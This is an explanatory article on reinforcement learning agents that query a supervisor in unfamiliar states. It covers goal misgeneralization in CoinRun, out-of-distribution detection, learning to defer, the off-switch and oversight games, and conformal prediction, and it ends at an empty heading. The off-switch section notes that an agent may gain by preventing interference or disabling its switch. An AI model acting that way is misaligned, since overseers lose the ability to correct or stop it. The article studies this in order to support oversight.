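# Asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar states: how it works for reinforcement learning agents and how it compares with other safety methods

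## Unfamiliar states and what an agent can do about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn a high numerical score. Engineers have applied it to games, robots and the control of nuclear fusion experiments. A program that scores well in training can still act badly in situations unlike those it trained in, and may look competent while doing so. One remedy is to let the program ask a person or another system what to do in such situations. Other remedies widen its training, restrict its actions or make it cautious about what its training left uncertain.

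### The basic vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this interaction as a loop. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a self-driving car means its position and speed, the road, and the traffic nearby. The agent picks an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to make high-reward behavior more likely. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end point, such as one level of a game or one car journey.

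The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no further help from the history before them. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted:

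r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for about 0.86. Regret, which matters for mathematical guarantees, is how far a policy's expected return falls below that of a reference policy. In work on asking for help, the reference is usually the policy of the supervisor, the person or system the agent can ask.

An agent often receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which may leave out part of the state. An image of a door could come from many places in a maze, each calling for a different action. A partially observable MDP models this situation. In a contextual MDP, a hidden setting (the context) fixes the rules or layout of each episode. Murphy's example is a video game that generates a new level at random each time the player starts. Each level is its own MDP, and the agent has to handle all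 of them.

### Why good training performance carries no assurance elsewhere

The contextual model makes the difficulty easy to state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a policy's overall performance as its expected return in each context, averaged according to how probable that context is:

J(π) = Σ p(c) · V(π, c)

Here p(c) is the probability of context c, and V(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in that context. Training increases J under the training probabilities, so a context with probability zero in training adds nothing to the sum, however badly the policy would behave there. Two policies that act identically in every state training can produce have the same J, even if they differ everywhere else. Which of them training produces depends on the inductive biases of the network and learning algorithm, which make some policies easier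 to reach than others.

An agent may still act well in an unfamiliar state, but there is no assurance that it will. Agents trained on random levels often handle new levels from the same generator, and a level the agent has never seen may still be similar to those it trained on. Errors can also compound within an episode, because the agent's actions help determine which states come next. One poor action in a slightly unfamiliar state can lead to a much less familiar one.

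A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. Designers can reduce such shifts but seldom rule them out. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists some ordinary causes for robots: people who get in the way, materials that a gripper cannot handle, and mechanical wear.

### Losing the skill and keeping the wrong goal

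The usual illustration of what can go wrong is a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding lava and moving monsters. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always sits next to a wall at the far right, although the rest of the level varies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) placed the coin at a random reachable spot in the test levels. The trained agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

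Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays capable in the new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their slides illustrate this in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives. The agent might then fall into the lava or get stuck, without reaching the coin or the wall.

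The distinction needs some care, since nobody can read a goal directly off a neural network. "Move right" fits the behavior in CoinRun, but so does "go to the tall wall at the end". The formal definition therefore works from behavior. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One explanation treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function, and averages the probability of τ over many candidate reward functions. The other treats the policy as a "device", a mechanism with no goal, and averages over many possible devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and yet, on average,

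p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

so that goal-directed behavior is the better explanation of what happened. The definition is more useful for clear thinking than for monitoring a deployed system. As its authors acknowledge, a sensible starting distribution over goals is hard to write down, and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

This failure requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, because an agent that has only memorized a sequence of moves will fail through incapacity instead. Second, there must be a proxy, which is another objective that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easily met, since realistic tasks need varied training anyway and complicated environments contain many proxies. A proxy may also be easier to learn than the intended objective because it relies on simpler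 features or gives more frequent feedback. In another of the group's games, the agent earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Chests outnumber keys in training, so gathering every key is a good strategy. When keys outnumber chests, an agent with the same habit wastes time collecting keys it cannot use, even though the objects are familiar and only their proportions have changed.

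Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of capability, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one risks only accidents. But accidents can also be severe, as when an incompetent driver kills someone. A stronger practical concern is that goal misgeneralization is harder to see. An observer can notice an agent stumbling, stalling or crashing, but a CoinRun agent on its way past the coin looks just like one that is playing well, unless the observer is watching the coin. This is a problem for any scheme in which the agent must recognize its own trouble, although Trinh and colleagues found that asking for help did improve results in this game.

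### What has changed: the view or the world

A designer also needs to know where a difference comes from. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not how the environment behaves, as when dirt settles on a camera lens. Such an anomaly may hide so much that a fully observed problem becomes a partially observed one. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function P(s′ | s, a), so the same action in the same state has different consequences. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives nightfall as a sensory shift for an agent trained in daylight, and a change in tire friction as a semantic one. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses wind and gravity as its semantic examples.

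The difference affects how soon anyone could notice the change. A smeared lens may be visible in a single image. Reduced friction may not show in any image, in which case it can be noticed only after the car has braked, or at least moved, and its motion differs from what training would predict. Both kinds of change can also happen together. Nasvytis and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice obscures the cameras and makes the road slippery.

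The two terms come from outside reinforcement learning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of machine learning more broadly, defines them for data that consist of inputs and labels. Under a sensory shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels stays the same, as when an animal classifier trained on photographs receives drawings of the same species. Under a semantic shift, the labels change too, as when a new species appears. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so these definitions don't carry over directly, and researchers have chosen different substitutes for the labels.

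Nasvytis and colleagues trace the resulting disagreement over what "out of distribution" means. Danesh and Fern (2021) used the phrase for changes in the dynamics of a process, which they divided into corrupted sensor readings and altered physics. Haider and colleagues (2023) reserved it for severe changes to the MDP itself, which leaves no term for sensor faults such as a dirty lens. Nasvytis and colleagues use "generalized out-of-distribution detection" to cover both sources. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) has five classes, for observation, temporal, distributional, action and dynamics anomalies. A stuck actuator would count as semantic under the two-way split because it changes what an action does, but under the five-class scheme it can fall in a different class from altered physics. Two detectors advertised for "out-of-distribution" states may therefore have been built to detect different kinds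 of anomaly.

CoinRun with the coin in the middle of the level fits neither side of the two-way split, because the image is accurate and the physics has not changed. The change is in the distribution of levels the agent meets, written p(c) in a contextual MDP. For deciding when an agent should ask for help, it is safer to define an out-of-distribution (OOD) state broadly, as any state unlike those the agent met in training, whatever the cause. Likeness is a matter of degree and has to be judged on features relevant to the task. A new background color, for example, may be as unusual as a moved coin but matter far less.

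### The available responses

An agent that may meet OOD states can respond, or its designers can prepare it, in eight main ways:

- It can query a supervisor for an action or advice in the current state, at the cost of the supervisor's time during deployment.
- It can hand over control and let another decision-maker carry on, which also costs most during deployment because someone competent has to be ready to take over.
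- It can abstain, either by doing nothing or by taking a default action assumed to be safe, and pay mainly in task performance because the work stops.
- It can act while a supervisor watches and blocks or overrides bad actions, which takes up that person's attention throughout deployment.
- Its designers can train it on wider situations, with most of the expense falling before deployment.
- It can adapt after the shift by learning from the new situations, and the main cost then falls during deployment, in the mistakes it makes while it learns.
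- It can act under constraints that rule out certain actions or states, at a cost in task performance whenever the rules exclude something useful.
- It can act pessimistically, assuming a bad outcome wherever its knowledge is thin, and lose task performance by passing up unfamiliar options that were in fact good.

These are only the main drawbacks. Someone also has to write the constraints before deployment, and waiting for an answer slows a robot down. The responses also overlap in practice. Trinh and colleagues describe an agent that refuses to act and requests assistance at the same moment, which combines an abstention with a query. For the car in the hailstorm, parking at the side of the road (a contingency action that Nasvytis and colleagues mention) could keep the passengers safe while a remote operator works out what to do next. A query alone would be a poor choice at highway speed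 if the answer took half a minute. The safe action also depends on the state, since pulling over is a sensible default on a wide road but a bad one in a tunnel.

Wider training exposes an agent to more situations before deployment, while adaptation lets it learn from unfamiliar ones afterwards. In the game CoinRun, designers can let the coin appear over a larger part of the level during training, as in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), or have an algorithm seek out levels that the agent handles badly. The first option requires them to anticipate that the coin's position might change. Trinh and colleagues add that more diverse training, or training in the real world, can be both costly and risky. Adaptation requires less foresight, but the agent needs some source of information about what has gone wrong, and rewards may be missing after deployment. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the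 game's name, an agent called ACE kept learning on the changed levels without receiving any reward information there. Adaptation also requires that the agent's early mistakes be survivable, so it does not help with catastrophes, which are errors that no amount of later good behavior can repair.

An agent that queries, hands over or abstains on its own initiative needs a trigger, a rule that uses some measurement of the current situation to decide when the agent should stop acting alone. If the trigger doesn't fire as the agent runs past the coin, even an excellent supervisor can't help. Constraints can work without the agent recognizing that a state is unfamiliar, provided that someone has foreseen the harm and can express it as a rule. A rule against touching lava wouldn't stop the agent from missing the coin. A human watcher doesn't need a signal from the agent either, but must notice the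 error in time to prevent it.

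## When a query is worth its cost

### A rule for a single decision

Suppose an agent has one decision to make. Acting alone, it errs with probability p. The supervisor errs with probability q, and a query costs c, which covers the supervisor's time and the delay. An error costs H, whoever makes it. Acting then has an expected cost of pH and asking an expected cost of c + qH, so asking is better when

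p > q + c/H

If H = 1,000, c = 5 and q = 0.01, the threshold is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, so the agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds 1.5%. At p = 0.05, for instance, the expected loss is 50 from acting and 15 from asking. The threshold is this low because an error is so much worse than a question. If H were only 100, the threshold would rise to 0.06. The agent therefore needs some idea of the stakes as well as of its own reliability. Estimating p from the agent's own signals is a separate and harder problem. If the supervisor is as likely to err as the agent, asking gains nothing even when c = 0.

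Now add a safe stop that costs s in lost work. The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is pH for acting alone, c + qH for asking and s for stopping. Asking costs 15 in the example, so stopping is better than asking whenever s is below 15. A warehouse robot that can pause at a cost of 8 should act alone while p is below 0.008, pause above that, and never ask. If a pause costs 40, the robot should act alone while p is below 0.015 and ask above that. But if the supervisor also finds the state unfamiliar and q rises to 0.05, asking costs 55, and pausing is better once p exceeds 0.04.

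### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1957 and 1970. Chow's classifier has a reject option, which lets it decline to answer at a fixed cost c, while an error costs 1. It should decline when its most probable category has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the one-step rule with H = 1 and q = 0. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of declining varies from input to input.

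Chow's rule is optimal if the classifier has the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A slightly weaker condition is enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two categories and c = 0.2, the classifier only needs to know that one category's probability exceeds 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Still, an agent with a threshold of 0.015 has to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 2% chance, which is hard for any estimator.

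A fixed threshold also does not account for where the human is more accurate than the classifier, and better probabilities would not fix this. Suppose there are 100 blurred images, on which a classifier is right 70% of the time and a person 60%, and 100 images of a rare defect, on which the classifier is right 90% of the time and the person 99%. If the classifier queries the person whenever its confidence is below 80%, the person labels the blurred images and the classifier labels the rare defects. Together they get 150 right. The classifier alone would get 160 right, and having the person label only the rare defects would raise the total to 169.

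Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to find that better division from examples of the human's decisions. This approach is called learning to defer. Their system has a classifier and a "rejector" that decides who answers, and the loss counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the human's errors on the cases it passes on. A query cost c(x) can be added to the human's side. Without that cost, the best possible rejector defers exactly when

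max over y of P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

where Y is the correct category and M is the human's answer. In words, the system defers when the human is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

Training on this loss directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag minimize a surrogate, a smoother loss that leads to the same decisions. They give the network one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary categories, and scale all the outputs so that they are positive and sum to 1. Writing f for these outputs, the loss on an example with correct category y and human answer m is

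−log f_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log f_defer(x)

The first term raises the output for the correct category. The second term applies only when the human was right, and it raises the output for deferral. When the loss is at its minimum, each category's output is proportional to that category's true probability, and the deferral output is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the human is right. Picking the largest output therefore makes the same choice as the best rejector.

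Joint training also lets a limited classifier concentrate on the cases it won't pass to the human. In 200 trials on artificial data, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method outperformed one that trained the classifier separately and then compared confidences, by 6.39 percentage points on average. The gain appeared only with a weighting that stopped the classifier from fitting cases the human already got right. With the other weightings they tried, the two methods performed about the same.

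In a test with small photographs and error rates taken from real annotators, their best version reached 96.29% accuracy, compared with 95.09% for the confidence method. But it passed about 48% of the images to the human, compared with about 21% for the confidence method. The test did not penalize queries. If it had, asking 28 more questions per hundred images to get 1.2 more correct answers would be worthwhile only if the penalty for an error were more than about 23 times the penalty for a question. In the running example the ratio is 200, so the extra questions would be worthwhile.

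The guarantee behind the surrogate assumes that the network can represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the guarantee does not carry over to a restricted family of models, where minimizing the surrogate may fail to find an error-free model even if the family contains one. A more basic difficulty with unfamiliar states is that the rejector learns where the human is better from examples drawn from one distribution, and outside it has to extrapolate both the agent's reliability and the human's.

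Later work also considers what to send with the question. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that picks an expert and, if useful, a paid source of information for that expert. The system should choose the combination with the lowest expected loss plus fees, so a source is worth using only if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. A robot's designer faces the same calculation when deciding whether to send a remote operator a full sensor log or a single image.

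### When one decision leads to another

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can remove later options, so H has to include the value of those options. For example, if a robot drills a hole in the wrong place, it wastes material worth 50 and ends a job on which it could still have earned 950, so H should be 1,000. If the robot counted only the material, it would compute a threshold of 0.01 + 5/50 = 0.11 and drill without asking at p = 0.10. Its expected loss would then be 100, compared with 15 if it had asked.

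Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of agents built on language models, that the decision to query should depend on whether the supervisor stepping in now would change the outcome. A high chance of failure is not enough to justify a query, because the job may fail whatever the supervisor does.

Waiting to ask can also be better, because the agent may learn something by itself. Say p is 0.05, and a harmless step that costs 2, such as looking from another angle, lowers p to 0.001 nine times in ten and otherwise raises it to 0.491. The agent can then act alone if p fell, at an expected cost of 1, and ask if p rose, at a cost of 15. The expected cost of the whole plan is 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.4, compared with 15 for asking at once. This works only if the extra step really is harmless.

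One answer may apply to many later states, which favors asking early. If the agent can reuse an answer in n similar states, it incurs c only once, and the threshold falls to q + c/(nH). In the running example with p = 0.012, a question is worth asking if its answer covers three or more such states, but not if it covers only one. However, the agent may misjudge the similarity or repeat a wrong answer n times.

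Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turn some of these considerations into a working method. It compares deferring now with deferring one step later. If the system defers, the expert chooses the treatment for that step. Both options allow for further deferrals afterwards, and the system defers when

Pr[ V(agent acts now) < V(expert acts now) − c ] > τ

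where V is the expected total reward from this point on and τ is a safety threshold. To estimate the probability, the method uses past treatment records to construct many plausible models of how patients respond. It then works backwards from the last step and counts the share of models in which deferring comes out ahead. The authors leave c to medical experts, and suggest a smaller value, hence more deferral, in critical care than in chronic care.

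Joshi and colleagues' artificial test shows why the timing of deferral matters. An episode has 15 steps and eight states, and every state earns a reward of 1 except state 6, which earns −5. The agent's bad actions occur in states 2, 3 and 4, where the reward is still 1, but they make state 6 more likely. The sequential method defers in those earlier states. A variant based only on the immediate reward defers in state 6, after the bad actions have already led there. They also used a diabetes simulator and records of HIV treatment. The table gives the total reward for the best-tuned version of each method, before any penalty for deferral, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets.

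| Task | Agent alone | Expert alone | Immediate reward only | Sequential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 (100%) | 8.03 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 (41%) | 36.93 (40%) |
| HIV, case 1 | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 (53%) | 14.79 (34%) |
| HIV, case 2 | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |

Looking ahead made almost no difference for diabetes, where the effects of a dose appear soon, and a large difference elsewhere. The combination can beat the expert because the expert is not better in every state, although the small margin in the first HIV case could be noise. The diabetes "clinician" was a learned policy, and the HIV figures are estimates from past records. These results are better evidence for deferring early than for how much patients would benefit.

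### Why a reward-maximizing agent would ask

The agents discussed so far share the supervisor's goal. An agent that treats its reward function as settled may have no reason to ask a supervisor whether to go ahead, and may even gain by preventing interference. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot does have reason to defer to a human. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximize value for the human but is uncertain about U.

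Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to the action being worth 100 and a 10% chance to it being worth −500. The expected value of acting is 90 − 50 = 40. If the human always judges correctly, she blocks the action when it is worth −500, so deferring to her is worth 90, or 50 more than acting. If she misjudges each case with probability e, deferring is worth 90 − 140e, which is better than acting as long as e is below about 36%. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 100, deferring to someone who makes mistakes can only reduce the expected value.

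Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and its slope π′ measures how closely her approval follows that value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty raises the robot's incentive to defer to her, provided that her decisions track what is good for her. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgment, so giving the toddler an off switch would be a mistake.

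The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and making the robot very uncertain would guarantee deference but leave it of little use. The game has only one round, asking carries no penalty, and the human is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide.

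The CoinRun agent would not meet the game's main condition, because nothing in its training made it uncertain whether running right was the goal. For agents like that, the designer has to make asking worthwhile by including the query and a penalty for it in the reward.

### Getting the price wrong

The query penalty in the agent's reward may differ from the real cost of a query. If the real cost stays at 5 but the designer sets the penalty at 100, perhaps to stop the agent from pestering people, the threshold rises from 0.015 to 0.11. At p = 0.10 the agent then acts alone and loses 100 on average, when asking would have cost 15. With no penalty, the threshold falls to 0.01, so at p = 0.012 the agent asks, at a real cost of 15, to avoid an average loss of 12. The waste is small for one query but adds up over thousands.

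A bonus for asking makes the agent ask even more often. In the running example, a bonus of 10 would make it ask every time. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) deliberately uses a bonus in work on antibiotic prescriptions, so that the algorithm takes over only where the doctor is particularly likely to choose badly.

Whether a query is worthwhile depends on its cost relative to the penalty for harm. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. The agent chooses to "play" or "ask" while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee", and the designer sets the costs of interaction and the penalty for safety violations. Overman and Bayati prove that some safe pair of policies uses the least oversight possible and that, under a mild further condition, a large enough violation penalty leads to it. The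 human can't override an agent that plays, so if the penalty is too small, nothing else in the game prevents the harm.

Setting the cost of a query well may not be enough if the human would ignore the question. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a failing shelf bracket. Going ahead would cost the operator 840 on average, and asking costs 100. The robot is unsure whether the operator cares enough about safety to want a stop. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that she does exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12, and the robot puts it at 0.5. But the operator can't see the bracket. She gives a 70% chance that the grasp is safe and worth 430, so she expects 301 − 252 = 49 from letting the robot proceed. Since she would approve anyway, the robot has no reason to ask, and the stack falls. Tong finds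 that the failure disappears if both sides treat a question as a credible warning of danger. In practice, this means the agent should tell the supervisor why it is asking.

### What must be true before asking can help

A query is useful only if the answer arrives before the agent has to act. A car at highway speed may not have time to wait, even if asking takes little effort. The delay includes the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation and any wait for the supervisor's attention.

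The agent also needs a safe way to wait. If an equally severe accident can happen during the wait with probability u, the expected cost of asking is roughly c + (q + u)H. With u = 0.03, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.015 to 0.045. A hovering drone has a small u in still air but a larger one in a storm, and the storm may be why it asked for help.

Finally, the supervisor must do better than the agent in that state, which general expertise doesn't guarantee and isn't strictly needed for. In a grid game, Overman and Bayati placed lava in the path of an already trained agent and gave it a supervisor who knew nothing about the goal and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask for help near the lava and still finished its task without a violation. A far more expert supervisor might not be able to help an agent with a dirty camera if the supervisor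 could see only through that camera.

A designer also can't rely on supervisors to say how reliable they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw software agents whose code contained silent defects. Their success at finding the defects varied a good deal between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. The designer has to estimate q from the supervisor's record on similar cases, and for a truly unfamiliar state there may be no such record.

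## Signals that tell the agent to ask

An agent can't observe its own chance of error, p, so it decides when to ask using a score that tends to change in states where it errs. Most such scores measure either how uncertain the policy is or how different the state is from the training data.

### Scores from the policy's outputs

When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the last layer of its network produces a number z_a for each action a. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into the policy's probabilities (omitting the state for brevity):

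π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The cheapest triggers use only these numbers.

| Score | Formula | The agent asks when the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | max_a π(a) | low |
| Margin | π(a₁) − π(a₂), for the two likeliest actions | low |
| Entropy | −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) | high |
| Energy | −log Σ_a exp(z_a) | high |

The highest action probability, the margin and the entropy can rank the same states differently. Suppose a robot has four actions. In one state their probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which gives a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. In another, one action has 0.5 and the other three share the rest equally, which gives a margin of 0.33 and an entropy of 1.24. The highest probability is the same in both, but a margin trigger fires more readily in the first state and an entropy trigger in the second. The first state might be harmless, for example if the robot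 is facing a pillar it could pass on either side.

Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 0 and 0, with 0.987 for the top action, but the energies are about −10 and −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example from image classification in which a familiar image gets a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an unfamiliar image gets 0.99 and −7.11. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the usual training loss for classifiers pushes energy down on familiar data. An agent that learns from reward has no labels for that loss, so the argument applies to it only loosely.

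The sign of the energy score is also easy to get wrong. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence as −log Σ exp(z_a), which is the energy itself, and has the agent ask when confidence is low. Taken literally, that rule would make the agent ask in the most familiar states, where energy is lowest.

### Disagreement, distance and prediction error

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different random resamples of the data. Its disagreement is the variance of the M models' predictions ŷ_m around their average ȳ:

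(1/M) Σ_m ‖ŷ_m − ȳ‖²

The models tend to agree where training data were plentiful and disagree where data were sparse. In front of the pillar, every model could give each side 50%, so entropy would be high but disagreement would be zero. Disagreement is therefore a better measure of missing knowledge than entropy. But models with the same design and data can make the same mistake, and every agent in a CoinRun ensemble might run past the coin.

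Distance scores compare the current situation, as a list of numbers x, with the training data. The Mahalanobis distance in *OOD-RL-Bench* is

(x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the training average, Σ is the covariance matrix (how the numbers vary together) and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. For example, suppose a wheel's motor current and speed have a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average, the score is about 4. If the current is equally high but the speed is two standard deviations below average, the score is 80, although neither reading is remarkable alone. The wheel may have jammed.

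This formula treats the training data as one roughly elliptical cloud. If the data form several clusters, a designer can instead use the distance from x to the k-th nearest training example. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) includes this score in its review, and the score also suits mathematical proofs about asking. Another option is kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely the training data cover the neighborhood of x and gives sparse regions a high score.

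Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, so other methods learn a representation first. Deep SVDD trains a network φ to map training observations into the smallest possible hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions) around a center c, and scores a new observation by its distance from that center, ‖φ(x) − c‖. An autoencoder compresses an observation and rebuilds it, and the rebuilding error is the score. This score fails when the network is flexible enough to rebuild unfamiliar observations well too.

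For changes that show only in motion, such as reduced friction, a designer can use a dynamics model, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. In the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues, each network in an ensemble draws several possible next states ŝ, and the score is the error of the closest one:

min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖²

Taking the minimum error across the guesses keeps ordinary randomness from raising the score, because one good guess is enough to keep it low. However, the agent can measure the error only after it acts, and a large error may just mean that the transition was always hard to predict.

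Small deviations can also add up. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is any of the scores above, ν its normal average and k a small allowance. If e_t stays 0.3 above average and k is 0.1, the total grows by 0.2 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after 25 steps. No single step would have looked alarming.

### From a score to a question

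The usual way to set a threshold needs only training data. Trinh and colleagues ran their trained agent on the original CoinRun levels, recorded the score at every step and used percentiles of those scores as thresholds. If the threshold is the 5th percentile of the highest probability, the agent would ask on 5% of training steps.

In deployment, the query rate is the share of steps with scores below the same threshold. It could rise from 5% to 30% if the new states make the policy less certain, but otherwise it could stay at 5% however badly the agent performs. In the levels with a moved coin, setting the threshold at the p-th percentile of each policy-output score led to queries on almost exactly p% of steps. This makes it easy to budget queries, but it also suggests that moving the coin hardly changed the overall spread of the scores. The supervisor's answers also affect the rate, because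 they take the agent to states it would not have reached alone.

A low false-alarm rate per step can still mean an interruption in nearly every episode. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 99% of 500-step episodes would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating on whole episodes. They record the highest CUSUM total in each of a set of normal episodes and choose the threshold that only 1% of these maxima exceed.

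A percentile fixes how often the agent asks in training, which may not be how often it should ask. Danesh and colleagues choose among percentiles by simulating deployment. They assume that neither the expert nor the deployment tasks are available beforehand, so they train a deliberately weak agent on a few training tasks and use the original agent as its expert. They try thresholds at every tenth percentile and keep the one that earns the most reward after subtracting penalties for queries. The simulation is realistic only if the weak agent performs about as badly on the training tasks as the original agent will in deployment, so the designer needs a rough estimate of the original agent's deployment performance in advance.

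### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that limits how often the correct answer gets left out. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's system, KnowNo, the model proposes four next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options y a confidence f(y).

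Before deployment, people label the correct option in N example scenarios. Each scenario gets a score κ = 1 − f(correct option), which is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer. For a tolerated failure rate ε, the threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario the robot keeps every option with f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

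With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, for example, q̂ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it might give the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. Both stay in the set, so it asks for help. If the confidences were 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl would stay in the set, and the robot would go ahead with it.

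The guarantee is

Pr(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, because it depends only on how the scores rank. When the new scenario's score is ranked with the 400 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places, so its chance of being among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%. This requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the 401 scenarios is equally probable. Ren and colleagues assume something slightly stronger, independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also tighten the threshold a little so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have collected.

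A plan of several steps breaks the assumption because each action affects what the robot encounters next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. With a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which adds options until their total confidence passes a set level, asked for help on 72% of steps to reach the same planning success.

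The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. When the researchers swapped in GPT-3.5, an older language model that was biased toward certain answer letters, the robot maintained 87% planning success by asking for help more often, raising the help rate from 67% to 86%.

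The exchangeability assumption is the main weakness for unfamiliar states, because it fails when a state is unlike the calibration scenarios. In such a state, the robot may ask more often if the model becomes less confident, or act alone on a wrong plan if the model stays confident. Even when the assumption holds, 85% is an average, which could combine 92% coverage in the nine-tenths of scenarios that are ordinary with 22% in the rest.

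### Why most alarms can be false

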